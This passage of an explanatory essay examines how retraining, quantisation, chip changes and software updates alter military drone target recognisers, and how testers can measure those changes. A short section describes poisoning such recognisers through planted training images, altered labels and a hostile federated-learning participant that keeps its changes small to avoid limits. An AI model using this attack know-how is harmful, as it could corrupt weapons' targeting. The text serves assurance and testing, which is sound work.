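These figures come from following each converter's documented recipe, and engineers who tuned the conversion would probably get better results. No manufacturer would knowingly install a model that had lost 84 points. The ResNet-50 rows show a more realistic problem, because a buyer who checked only accuracy might accept either version.

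Converting one model successfully is also weak evidence that the next will convert well. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) reports two models with the same architecture and similar scores at full precision, but whose scores differed by up to 25 per cent after quantisation. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the result shows that a gap this large can occur but doesn't show how common it is.

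Developers can find most bad conversions with a small test by comparing the converted model's answers with the original's, instead of comparing accuracy. Before converting any models, Rane selected the 200 images on which the original model's top two scores were closest. Forty conversions of image models changed at least 0.5 per cent of the answers on the full test, and all 40 also changed at least one answer in this set. Two of the 40 changed no answers in a random set of 200 images.

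Comparing a model's scores before and after quantisation doesn't require labels, which helps when there is plenty of footage but few analysts. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, tested classifiers that label growths in breast X-rays as malignant or benign. Quantisation lowered one classifier's accuracy from 73.0 to 66.5 per cent. In the 123 of 1,152 cases where the scores before and after conversion differed most, the 8-bit model was right only 30.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

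### Another chip or another compiler

The scores from a model with fixed weights can differ in their last digits from chip to chip, and those digits determine the label when an image lies exactly on the boundary between two labels. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) present an image that two Intel processors label a shirt, with a score of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labels a coat. Finding this image took a deliberate search.

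Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed models on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, and got up to 26 different sets of scores for the same input. As in training, the scores differ because chips group their additions differently and because the software on graphics processors picks whichever routine runs fastest. It chooses just before the first calculation, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change the choice. One graphics processor produced four different sets of scores when it ran the same model on the same picture 33 times. These differences rarely changed the label given to a natural picture.

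Rane's results agree, since none of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed any answers. But an engineer who asked TensorRT for 32 bits and left the defaults alone would not have got a strict 32-bit calculation, because the default setting allows a shorter number format inside the multiplications. With that setting, nine of MobileNetV3's 7,854 answers changed.

A model's predictions can vary more between chips in 8-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one quantised model with fixed scales on seven kinds of hardware, including a Jetson AGX Orin. In 32-bit arithmetic, all 1,000 predictions matched between every pair of devices. In 8-bit, they all matched only when both devices used the same integer routine. For other pairs, between 958 and 965 matched, with no visible loss of accuracy.

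*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. On one ARM processor, two code paths gave identical 8-bit results but different 32-bit ones. Both findings can be right. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, but the chip must convert that total back to 8 bits for the next layer, and two routines may round it differently. A difference of one step in an 8-bit number is far larger than a difference in the last digit of a 32-bit one.

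Some differences come from software errors. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes two detectors moved to a Jetson. One lost 0.31 points at 8-bit precision. The other lost 3.24 points even at 16-bit precision, which the paper attributes to a faulty version of one operation. That operation calculates the wrong values, but it still runs and the detector still produces detections, so someone expecting a small loss from rounding could easily have accepted this one. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes building each converted model on the device that will run it and measuring its accuracy again there. A drone maker that changes its supplier of onboard computers has reason to do the same.

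### A new camera or a new way of preparing the picture

A model's input is rarely the raw picture from the camera. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, describe a chain for satellites in which software corrects the raw image, aligns it and cuts it into tiles before a ship detector runs. Each step can change the detector's answers. For their own training images, they also stretched the brightness between two limits:

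new value = (pixel − low) / (high − low)

Suppose a drone's software rescales the pixel values in each infrared picture so that a lower limit becomes 0 and an upper limit becomes 1. It sets the limits so that the darkest 2 per cent and the brightest 2 per cent of pixels fall outside them. In one picture the limits are 80 and 180, so ground at 100 becomes 0.20 and a vehicle at 140 becomes 0.60. A programmer then simplifies the code to use the lowest and highest pixel values as the limits. Most pictures change little, but in one with a small fire at 580, the ground becomes 0.04 and the vehicle 0.12. The contrast between them drops from 0.40 to 0.08, and a test set without fires would not reveal the problem.

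Changing the lens can change how large objects appear in the image. If the new lens shows a scene twice as wide on the same number of pixels, a vehicle that was 40 pixels across is now 20.

Published measurements of such changes in military recognisers are hard to find. The retina experiment described earlier, in which equally good models diverged on an unfamiliar camera, is a reason for caution, but it did not measure the effect on drones. Goudemant and colleagues used images that had already been corrected on the ground, and they name raw images as the main next step. A developer could measure the effect by recording the same vehicles with the old and new cameras side by side and counting the changed answers.

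### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a model scores 200 military vehicles and 2,000 other objects as follows:

| Score | Military vehicles | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | 150 | 20 |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 20 | 30 |
| Below 0.50 | 30 | 1,950 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, the drone detects 150 of the vehicles and raises 20 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 0.50 raises the detections to 170 and the false alarms to 50. The share of alarms that are false nearly doubles, from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the scores have not changed.

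A converted model may need a new cut-off to behave as it did before. At a cut-off of 0.30, the ship detector missed 267 vessels before quantisation and 394 after, while its false alarms fell from 236 to 198. Three-quarters of the vessels that both versions found scored lower in the 8-bit version. Goudemant and colleagues recovered most of the lost vessels by lowering the cut-off to 0.10, but this produced more false alarms. For a satellite choosing which pictures to send to Earth, a false alarm wastes some bandwidth. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar effect in language models, where 4-bit rounding lowered confidence in the right answer, mostly where that confidence was already low.

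As long as the scores stay fixed, lowering the cut-off can only add detections, but the rules that act on those detections can still make the software choose the wrong object. If the software steers towards the nearest detected object, a tractor that now passes the cut-off can make the drone turn away from a tank behind it.

Many systems also require an object to pass the cut-off in several frames in a row. Suppose a tank passes in 90 per cent of frames and a certain tractor in 20 per cent. If frames were independent, a three-frame rule would accept the tank about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) and the tractor 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). A two-frame rule would accept the tank 81 per cent of the time and the tractor 4 per cent, so changing the setting from three frames to two makes this false alarm five times as likely. Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice either rule would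 accept the tractor more often than these figures suggest.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a timing error in the control computer. Programmers had written the Patriot's software by hand, without machine learning, and investigators could find the fault in particular instructions.

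After the radar picks up a missile, the software predicts where it will appear next and looks only in that area, the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer cut them off to fit 24 bits. Every time therefore came out short by about one part in a million, or more exactly 1/2²⁰. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds:

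360,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO puts the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres. (At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, it would be about 575 metres. Either is far more than the 137 metres at which the target left the gate.)

Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out in July 1992 that this error alone should have been harmless. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are short by nearly the same amount, the error cancels. But programmers had modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one modification added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. For two pulses one second apart, the software could now subtract an old-style time from an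 accurate one:

360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

GAO does not mention the incomplete change, and Skeel does not name his source for it. But his account explains how an error of one part in a million could throw the radar off by hundreds of metres, which the rounding alone does not. If he is right, the new routine was better than the old one and would have passed any test of the routine alone, but installing it in only some places made the weapon worse. A drone maker could make the same mistake by installing a newly quantised model that gives lower scores without lowering the cut-off to match.

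The Army had two weeks' warning, because on 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, and the system would no longer track a Scud. Officials did not work this out, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

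The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape carrying the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and was installed at the battery some time after the attack. Installing a new version meant shutting a Patriot down for at least an hour or two. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

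## How updates reach weapons in service

Programmers only had to rewrite instructions to correct the Patriot software, and the new version then took ten days to reach Dhahran. Developers who retrain a recogniser must collect footage, label it, train on it and convert the trained model before they can send an update.

### How fast the US Navy can retrain

Some of the few published figures come from Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which retrains the software that recognises mines for the US Navy's unmanned underwater vehicles. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Latent AI, one of the suppliers, quotes a DIU official as saying that a model has to adapt because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

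Official statements reached the public through the trade press. ExecutiveBiz reports a 97 per cent cut in updating time at an exercise in autumn 2023, and gCaptain carries a DIU official's statement that the project halved the time needed to search the sea floor. Domino Data Lab, the main contractor, gives other figures in *Mean time to effect* (2026).

| Who gives the figure | What it measures | Before | After |
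|---|---|---|---|
| DIU and Navy | Updating a model, at an exercise | not given | 97% less time |
| DIU | Searching the sea floor for mines | not given | half the time |
| Domino | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino | Installing it on the vehicles | 6 months | 6 days |

A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves five or six days, so the official figure and Domino's installation figure may well describe the same improvement. The 12-month figure is more doubtful, because Latent AI puts retraining and updating together at up to six months. The Reuters report in Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) gives the same estimate, though a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment for it. Domino also has a financial interest in the project's reported success. It received $16.5 million for the project in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal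 amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and an award of up to $99.7 million a year later.

None of these figures measures how often the Navy installs a new model. A team that can finish a cycle in six days might still run only two a year.

Domino says that before the project, the Navy tied recognition software updates to hardware maintenance, so a vehicle had to return to get one. The project separated the two schedules. A submerged vehicle presumably still has to surface to receive a new model, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

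Updates may reach surface ships by a faster route. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), an article on an investment site, describes a contract announced on 22 October 2026 to put recognition software on five US destroyers. The system combines camera and infrared pictures for the bridge crew and sends selected clips ashore for retraining. The installation date is not public, so the article shows only that an update cycle is planned.

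Comparable figures for Ukraine are hard to find. Drone makers there, such as The Fourth Law, train recognisers on combat footage, but this does not show how often they replace them. The most ambitious target comes from Scaleout, a Swedish company that supplies software for updating models in the field. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, describes releasing several versions within a single day or operation in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. He presents this as the advantage armies should aim for, not as something they already do.

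### One update from footage to installation

Suppose an army notices that its drones are failing to recognise tanks covered in tyres. To fix this, it first needs pictures of such tanks. An attack drone that hits its target destroys any footage it has not transmitted, so the army may end up with more pictures from reconnaissance flights, taken from higher up, than from the last seconds of an attack.

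Nobody can label all the footage. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Hellander describes software that picks out the most useful frames, such as those with uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects or changed conditions. This is called active learning, and it does not change the model's weights by itself. It can easily miss confident mistakes. If the model scores a silage heap at 0.95 for "tank", a search for uncertain detections will not find it.

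People then label the selected frames. An analyst may have no way to find out what a smudge 20 pixels wide was, and a tired analyst may accept the old model's answer, passing any mistake on to the new model.

The enemy can also influence the pictures. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort the data from which a weapon adapts. For example, an enemy who paints white triangles on burnt-out wrecks may get hundreds of pictures of the marked wrecks into the training set, all correctly labelled "not a target". The retrained model may then learn to ignore a working tank with a triangle on it. Someone with access to the training files could cause the same error more directly by changing labels. A test set without triangles would not reveal either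 attack.

In Scaleout's procedure, the developers fine-tune the model on the new frames and test it against a benchmark. They can then run it in shadow mode, where it processes the same frames as the installed model but has no control over the weapon. The team can count how often the two models disagree without labelling the frames, and look at the frames where they do. Shadow mode needs enough computing power for two models, and it covers only the scenes the drone encounters. It also can't show where the new model would have steered the drone, and therefore what the camera would have recorded next.

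After an operator approves the candidate, the file has to reach the weapons. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes software that sends a new version to one drone or a whole swarm without manual work, and Red Hat's *Northern lights* reports a demonstration in which one operator updated a fleet cut off from outside networks. Such systems also let one operator send a bad model to every drone. A digital signature can prove that nobody altered the file after approval, but it does not protect against an image that someone planted in the training data.

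Weapons with different chips need separate conversions of the model, and each conversion can change the model's answers even though the weights came from one training run. The installer also has to replace everything that belongs with the model, including its cut-off and the code that prepares its pictures.

If the update turns out badly, the team can return to the previous model, called a rollback, provided the drone or ground station has kept a copy. The rollback must also restore the old cut-off, and it brings back the previous model's failure on tanks with tyres. A drone that is out of contact cannot receive the order to roll back. According to Hellander, a disconnected unit in Scaleout's system continues with its last approved model. This is sensible if that model works, but if it is the faulty one, the drone will keep using it while out of contact.

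### One version or several in the same fleet

Suppose two drones fly over each of 1,000 tractors. The old model mistakes 40 of them for tanks, and so does the new one, but only 10 tractors fool both. (For simplicity, each model gives the same answer from both drones.)

| Versions on the two drones | Tractors that fool both drones | Tractors that fool only one | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
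| Old and old | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| New and new | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Old and new | 10 | 60 | 80 |

Mixing versions leaves the number of false detections unchanged but spreads them over more tractors. If either drone may attack alone, the mixed pair endangers 70 tractors instead of 40. If both must agree before an attack, it endangers 10. Two versions therefore provide some check on each other, while copies of the same model provide almost none, however many drones carry them. But requiring agreement also means the pair will miss tanks that only one version recognises.

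Armies usually get mixed fleets by accident, because they can't update every weapon at once. If developers released four versions a day and each drone connected once a day at its own time, about a quarter of the fleet would carry each of the last four versions. Differences in hardware make fleets more mixed, and Hellander lists updating a mixed fleet safely among the hardest practical constraints. Some differences are deliberate. On the website of SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, Scaleout advertises "per-node model personalisation", which means adapting the model to each unit.

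Mixed versions cause more trouble when drones share what they detect. Scaleout's drones record an object's class, position in the picture, confidence score and time, and send the record to the ground station and other drones. The old model might score a vehicle at 0.58 and the new one at 0.64. With a shared cut-off of 0.60, only detections from the new model would pass. Sending the model's version with each record would let the receiver apply the right cut-off and help an investigator explain why two drones treated the same vehicle differently.

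### Learning on the weapon and learning across units

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. A drone could take a training step after each flight, or even during one. It would first need a label for what it saw, and a drone flying alone has no person to supply one. If it uses its own answers as labels, a model that has mistaken one tractor for a tank becomes more confident that the next tractor is a tank. Drones that learn separately also end up with different weights, so a test of one no longer covers the rest.

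Federated learning combines training from several places without collecting the pictures. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains the attraction for armies, which take a security risk when they send sensitive footage to a central server. Each unit receives the same model, trains it on its own pictures and returns only the changed weights. In the most common method, a central computer averages them in proportion to the number of pictures:

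new weight = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + n₃ × w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

If three units have 600, 300 and 100 pictures and return 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20 for one weight, the new value is 0.41. The central computer sends the averaged model back, and the cycle repeats. The model can stay frozen on the drones between updates, so federated learning does not require a weapon that learns in flight.

Scaleout says that a battalion that encounters new camouflage can in this way improve detection for every other unit. Its mistakes also spread to the other units. A unit that trains on snow-covered forest changes the weights of drones over a city, and the staff there can't look at the forest pictures to find out why. A hostile participant can do more damage. If the smallest unit returned 10 instead of 0.20, the average would rise from 0.41 to 1.39. The central computer can limit how far any unit may move a weight,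 but a patient attacker can stay below the limit by making small changes over time. Hellander himself says that the shared changes need validation and auditing.

There seems to be no public evidence that any fielded weapon uses either method, though armies could be using them in secret. Hellander says that onboard learning "exists in research" and that uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious assurance problems. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* calls for research into adaptive recognition for underwater vehicles, which suggests that the US Navy was still looking for the technology at the time. Areej discusses the Zaporizhzhia strike and a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones had attacked without a communications link, but does not count either as a case of a weapon adapting to battlefield data.

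Federated learning is closer to use. Scaleout has developed it for reconnaissance drones through NATO's startup accelerator, and Oracle describes training on a portable computer built for use in the field. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports a test for the Swedish Air Force with one computer at an air base and another in a laboratory. When the testers cut the laboratory's connection, the computer there kept detecting objects and selecting frames, then sent its records once the link returned. According to the article, these demonstrations precede any official NATO order or combat use.

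### What the ALMA drone did

In January 2026, BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), a drone with onboard software from Scaleout, over a snow-covered range at Karlskoga in Sweden. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

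People set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a pilot stood by but did not intervene, and the drone stayed connected throughout. Hellander says the recognition software ran without connectivity. Both statements can be true if the link was there for safety and the software did not use it.

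Scaleout's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, claims that the company enabled drones to "learn and operate" in the Arctic at this event, though Karlskoga is some 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. The company's engineering account does not support the word "learn". It describes YOLOv8 Nano, a small ready-made object detector, running on a Jetson Orin Nano, and mentions no training in flight. Tom's Hardware treats the flight in that account as a separate demonstration, but the account also places it at Karlskoga and gives the same temperature, −18 °C, that Hellander gives for the demonstration with BAE.

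During the flight, the drone stored each detection, refined its estimate of the target's position and reordered its list of targets as new ones appeared. If it lost sight of a vehicle, it could fly to the last known position and look again. A frozen model can do all this because the software around it stores the records. According to the engineering account, retraining happens at ground stations, before Scaleout sends out a new version. The published evidence suggests that the model's weights did not change between takeoff and the moment the drone dropped the explosive.

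### Operators who know the old model

People who work with a recogniser learn where it fails, so an update that makes it more accurate can still let more errors through if the remaining errors are on different kinds of picture. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 of its answers. The old model gets 100 wrong, 80 of them on snowy ground. The operator has learned to check every snowy picture and catches those 80, but the other 20 errors reach the final decision. An update cuts the errors to 60, raising accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent, but only 10 of them are on snow. The operator still checks only the snowy pictures, so 50 errors now reach the final decision.

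Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve a program's accuracy and still make the person and the program perform worse together, because the new errors contradict what the person has learned. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the earlier example of a retrained recogniser, which lost 300 of 9,400 correct answers, compatibility is 9,100 / 9,400, about 97 per cent. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on any of their three decision tasks, so they added a penalty for new errors to the training loss, much as focal distillation later did.

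An update with a high compatibility score can still surprise the operator. The score counts every lost answer equally, but in the snow example the damage depends on whether the 50 unexpected errors fall on pictures that the operator no longer checks.

Later evidence suggests that people don't necessarily adjust their behavior when an update changes what they see. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, varied how much a program's explanations of its advice changed after an update. The changes could affect people's trust and satisfaction, but not how often they followed the advice. Both studies used civilian tasks, and neither tested drone pilots.

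The same problem could well arise with a drone that locks onto a target its pilot has chosen. A pilot who has learned that the old model never locks onto haystacks may stop looking closely once the red flash appears. If the new model does lock onto them, he has about 500 metres of flight to notice the mistake, assuming he can still call the drone off. A mixed fleet makes it harder to learn new habits, because the next drone may carry the old version.

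Pilots would benefit from seeing the version on their screen and from a short set of pictures on which the old and new models disagree. The developers can take those pictures from shadow mode. Pilots need to practice with the pictures before the first mission, and a six-day update cycle leaves little time for that.

When no pilot watches the final approach, the weapon's use depends on how the person choosing the area and the kind of target expects it to behave. A commander may have learned that the old model ignores farm machinery and therefore sends drones over farmland. After an update, the commander is relying on experience with a model the drones no longer use.

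## What testing a retrained model can show

Before an army installs a recogniser that it has retrained to find tanks with tyres on them, it has to test the exact model the drones will carry, after conversion, on the same chip and with the same cut-off. A good result from another training run doesn't show that this model is good enough, even if both runs used the same recipe, because the two models may respond differently to snow or silage.

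A manufacturer that expects to retrain every few weeks also wants to know how often its recipe produces a good model. To find out, it has to train many models, changing only the seed, and count how many meet the requirement. Even if a recipe works nine times out of ten, nobody should install the model from the run that fails. An army could install a good model from an unreliable recipe, as long as it doesn't expect the next run to turn out as well.

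Ten good models from ten training runs don't show that bad runs are rare. If 26 per cent of runs produced bad models, ten runs in a row would still all be good about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰). To show with the same confidence that no more than 5 per cent of runs produce bad models, the manufacturer needs 59 good models in a row. Revising the training data changes the training recipe, so strictly the manufacturer must then start the count again.

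The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the American rulebook for operational tests of AI-enabled weapons, tells testers to consider that the same training inputs can produce different models over several runs, but it doesn't set a number of runs. Government testers may not be able to do any training runs themselves. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that American defence programmes separate the organisations that develop AI from those that test it, which makes many existing test methods inadequate. Testers who receive only a model's weights can test that model but not the process that trained it. The manual therefore tells test organisations to work to secure access to training data, models and training settings through the contract.

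### The best of ten runs

Suppose a team trains ten models, each with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, and tests them on 500 images. By the earlier formula for a recogniser with two possible answers, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best result will be around 96.1 per cent, even though the model that achieved it is no better than the others. With 10,000 images, the best result would exceed the true accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

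The effect can be much larger in a small group of images. Suppose each model misses one in ten snow-covered tanks, and the test includes 20 of them. A given model has a 12 per cent chance of finding all 20 (0.9²⁰). If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten finds them all is

1 − 0.878¹⁰ ≈ 73 per cent

The team could then report a perfect record in snow for a model that misses a tenth of the tanks.

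The American manual lists repeating the training until the model reaches the required performance. This is normal practice, but the score at which training stops then overstates the model's performance. A second test set, kept for the final scoring, avoids this. The manual provides for an independent test set that developers never see. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British directive on dependable AI, requires separate training, test and verification data, with a separate team using the verification data.

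### No failures in 3,000 trials

A weapon's buyers may want to know how rarely it makes a particular mistake, such as taking a tractor for a tank. Let p be the probability of this failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

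Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a retrained model completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 / n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

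This bound assumes that the trials are independent. If a team films 30 tractors for 100 frames each, it has 3,000 frames but closer to 30 independent trials, because a model that gets one frame of a tractor right will probably get the next one right too. The bound is then nearer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent.

The trials also have to resemble the weapon's use. If only 30 of 3,000 separate encounters take place in snow, completing them all without a failure lets testers rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent in snow. Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory, warns that people who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough.

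### What survives retraining

None of the old model's 3,000 trials tested the new model, but some of that evidence can still be useful if the testers make further assumptions.

Retraining doesn't change the airframe or the explosive charge, so earlier tests of them remain valid. Tests of an unchanged tracker remain valid only if the new model gives it similar detections. A tracker that works when bounding boxes jump by two pixels between frames may lose the target when they jump by ten.

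Testers can also use the disagreement rate D. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + D

Measuring D requires no labels. If the two models agree on all of 3,000 independent new inputs, D is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the old model's failure rate is also below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the new model's failure rate is below 0.2 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence. This method works for small changes, such as a strict 32-bit conversion for another chip. It rarely helps with retraining, because two models with 95 per cent accuracy typically disagree on about one image in twenty, which raises the limit on the new failure rate to 5.1 per cent.

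A third option is to give old trials less weight than new ones, on the assumption that successive models have similar failure rates. If each old trial counts as a fifth of a new one, the 3,000 old trials replace 600 new ones, and the testers need only 2,400 more. Somebody has to justify that weight, and the best support would be a long record of earlier updates in which the old failure rate predicted the new one, which a weapon on its second version doesn't have.

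The labelled images, simulated scenes and test scripts can be reused in any case. They may have taken months to prepare, but running a new model through them takes little effort.

### Comparing the old and new models on the same images

A paired comparison runs both models on the same images. The test uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better.

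Suppose a critical subset contains 200 images of farm vehicles. The new model gets 9 wrong that the old one got right (negative flips) and gets 3 right that the old one got wrong. If losses and gains were equally likely, the 12 changes would be like 12 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 9 or more losses is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.073

The bracket contains the number of ways to get exactly 9, 10, 11 and 12 losses. A two-sided test also counts results equally lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the probability to about 0.15. This is the p-value, and testers conventionally call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. They would therefore find no significant difference between the old model and one that lost three times as many farm vehicles as it gained.

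That result doesn't show that the new model is safe. If the update had made losses three times as likely as gains, a test with 12 changed answers would detect the difference only 39 per cent of the time. With 400 images and the same proportions (18 losses and 6 gains), the p-value would be 0.02.

It is more useful to estimate how large the loss could be. The net loss is 6 images out of 200, or 3 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 6.4. If the army will accept a loss of at most 2 points, the testers must show that the new model stays within that limit. These results don't show that, because the interval includes larger losses, so the testers need more images.

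*JSP 936 Part 1* suggests that a replacement may sometimes need to be "Globally At Least Equivalent" to existing performance targets. Read literally, this standard could allow a model to handle tractors worse if it detects tanks better. Critical subsets of the test cases therefore need their own limits.

Checking many subsets also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent subsets and a significance threshold of 0.05, an update that changed nothing on balance could still have up to a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real losses. Testers can instead respond to an alarm by collecting more images of that kind and testing again on those.

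### From stored images to live flights

A practical approach is to run the cheapest tests first and drop bad candidates early, starting with regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that worked before. The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an AI update, partly to catch catastrophic forgetting. For a recogniser, the regression set would include past failures that developers have fixed and images on which a mistake would do the most harm, but it would cover only problems that somebody already knows about.

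The testers then break the results down by subgroup, such as weather, distance and type of vehicle, which leaves few images in each. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, three cameras and ten vehicle types make 600 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images has about 17 for each. Even if the model fails on none of the 17, the upper bound on its failure rate for that combination is 16 per cent.

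Stress tests add conditions missing from the stored footage, such as heavy blur or a new camouflage pattern, but the simulated versions may not be realistic. Artificial snow, for example, may lack the features of real snow that cause the model to make errors.

Stored footage is also limited because it doesn't change when the drone turns. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, describes how makers of self-driving cars deal with this. They replay recorded data, replay it with computer-generated objects added, and then use full simulation, in which the vehicle's actions affect what its sensors receive next. They also test on tracks and public roads. A drone simulator could show whether a new model that briefly mistakes a shed for a tank corrects the mistake as the drone gets closer. However, simulated images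 may give misleading results, because a model can respond to details that people don't notice. The British directive advises developers to check synthetic data with this in mind.

Live flights add real vibration, weather and radio interference. A programme might afford 30 for each update, far too few to measure how often a rare error occurs. They are much better at finding faults in the installation, such as a missing cut-off file. A fault that affects one flight in ten has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 flights.

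If the new model passes its tests, it can run beside the old one in shadow mode. Checking where the two disagree won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

Monitoring continues after installation. The American manual calls for timely detection of data drift, a shift in the inputs away from those the developers planned for, and for the ability to return to an earlier version. Programme managers must also set criteria for when a fielded system needs more operational testing. Attack drones provide little data for monitoring, and their operators may never learn what a drone hit. Monitoring also finds some errors only after they have done harm.

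A failure late in testing can be expensive. If a live flight exposes a weakness and the developers retrain the model to correct it, they have to run the regression tests again on the new weights.

### How a test set wears out

If developers add the test images a model got wrong to its training data, the retrained model may pass because it has learned those particular images. The test set then no longer predicts how well the model will perform on new images.

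Keeping the images secret slows this down but doesn't stop it. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-trial test without a failure. If a supplier submits ten such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Faster testing can shorten the useful life of a test set. The National Academies report that one developer working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. Suppliers could then quickly compare new models on withheld test data. This is an advantage, but a supplier that gets a result every day can learn as much about a test set in a month as it once did in years.

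Testers can limit the number of submissions, report only whether a model passed, and save a separate test set for the final decision. They can also add new images, and the American manual provides for an independent test set that grows over time. When the set grows, testers have to score the old model again too, because a harder test could otherwise make the new model look worse than the old one.

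### What defence guidance asks for

The National Academies recommend an operational test before an armed force fields any substantive update to an AI system that can produce lethal effects. They call this a "mini-OT" and expect that testers could run it in a realistic simulation. The test should cover both the old operating conditions and the newly observed ones. They expect the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the changes, with later versions usually needing less.

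The scope of a change made by retraining is hard to judge, because adding even a few pictures to the training data can change many of the network's answers. How often the old and new models disagree would be a better measure of scope than the number of pictures added.

The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to explain when, how and how often developers train the models, and to identify the regression tests and validation this training requires. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. It would cover a typical tank recogniser but not the simulator-trained flight controller described earlier.

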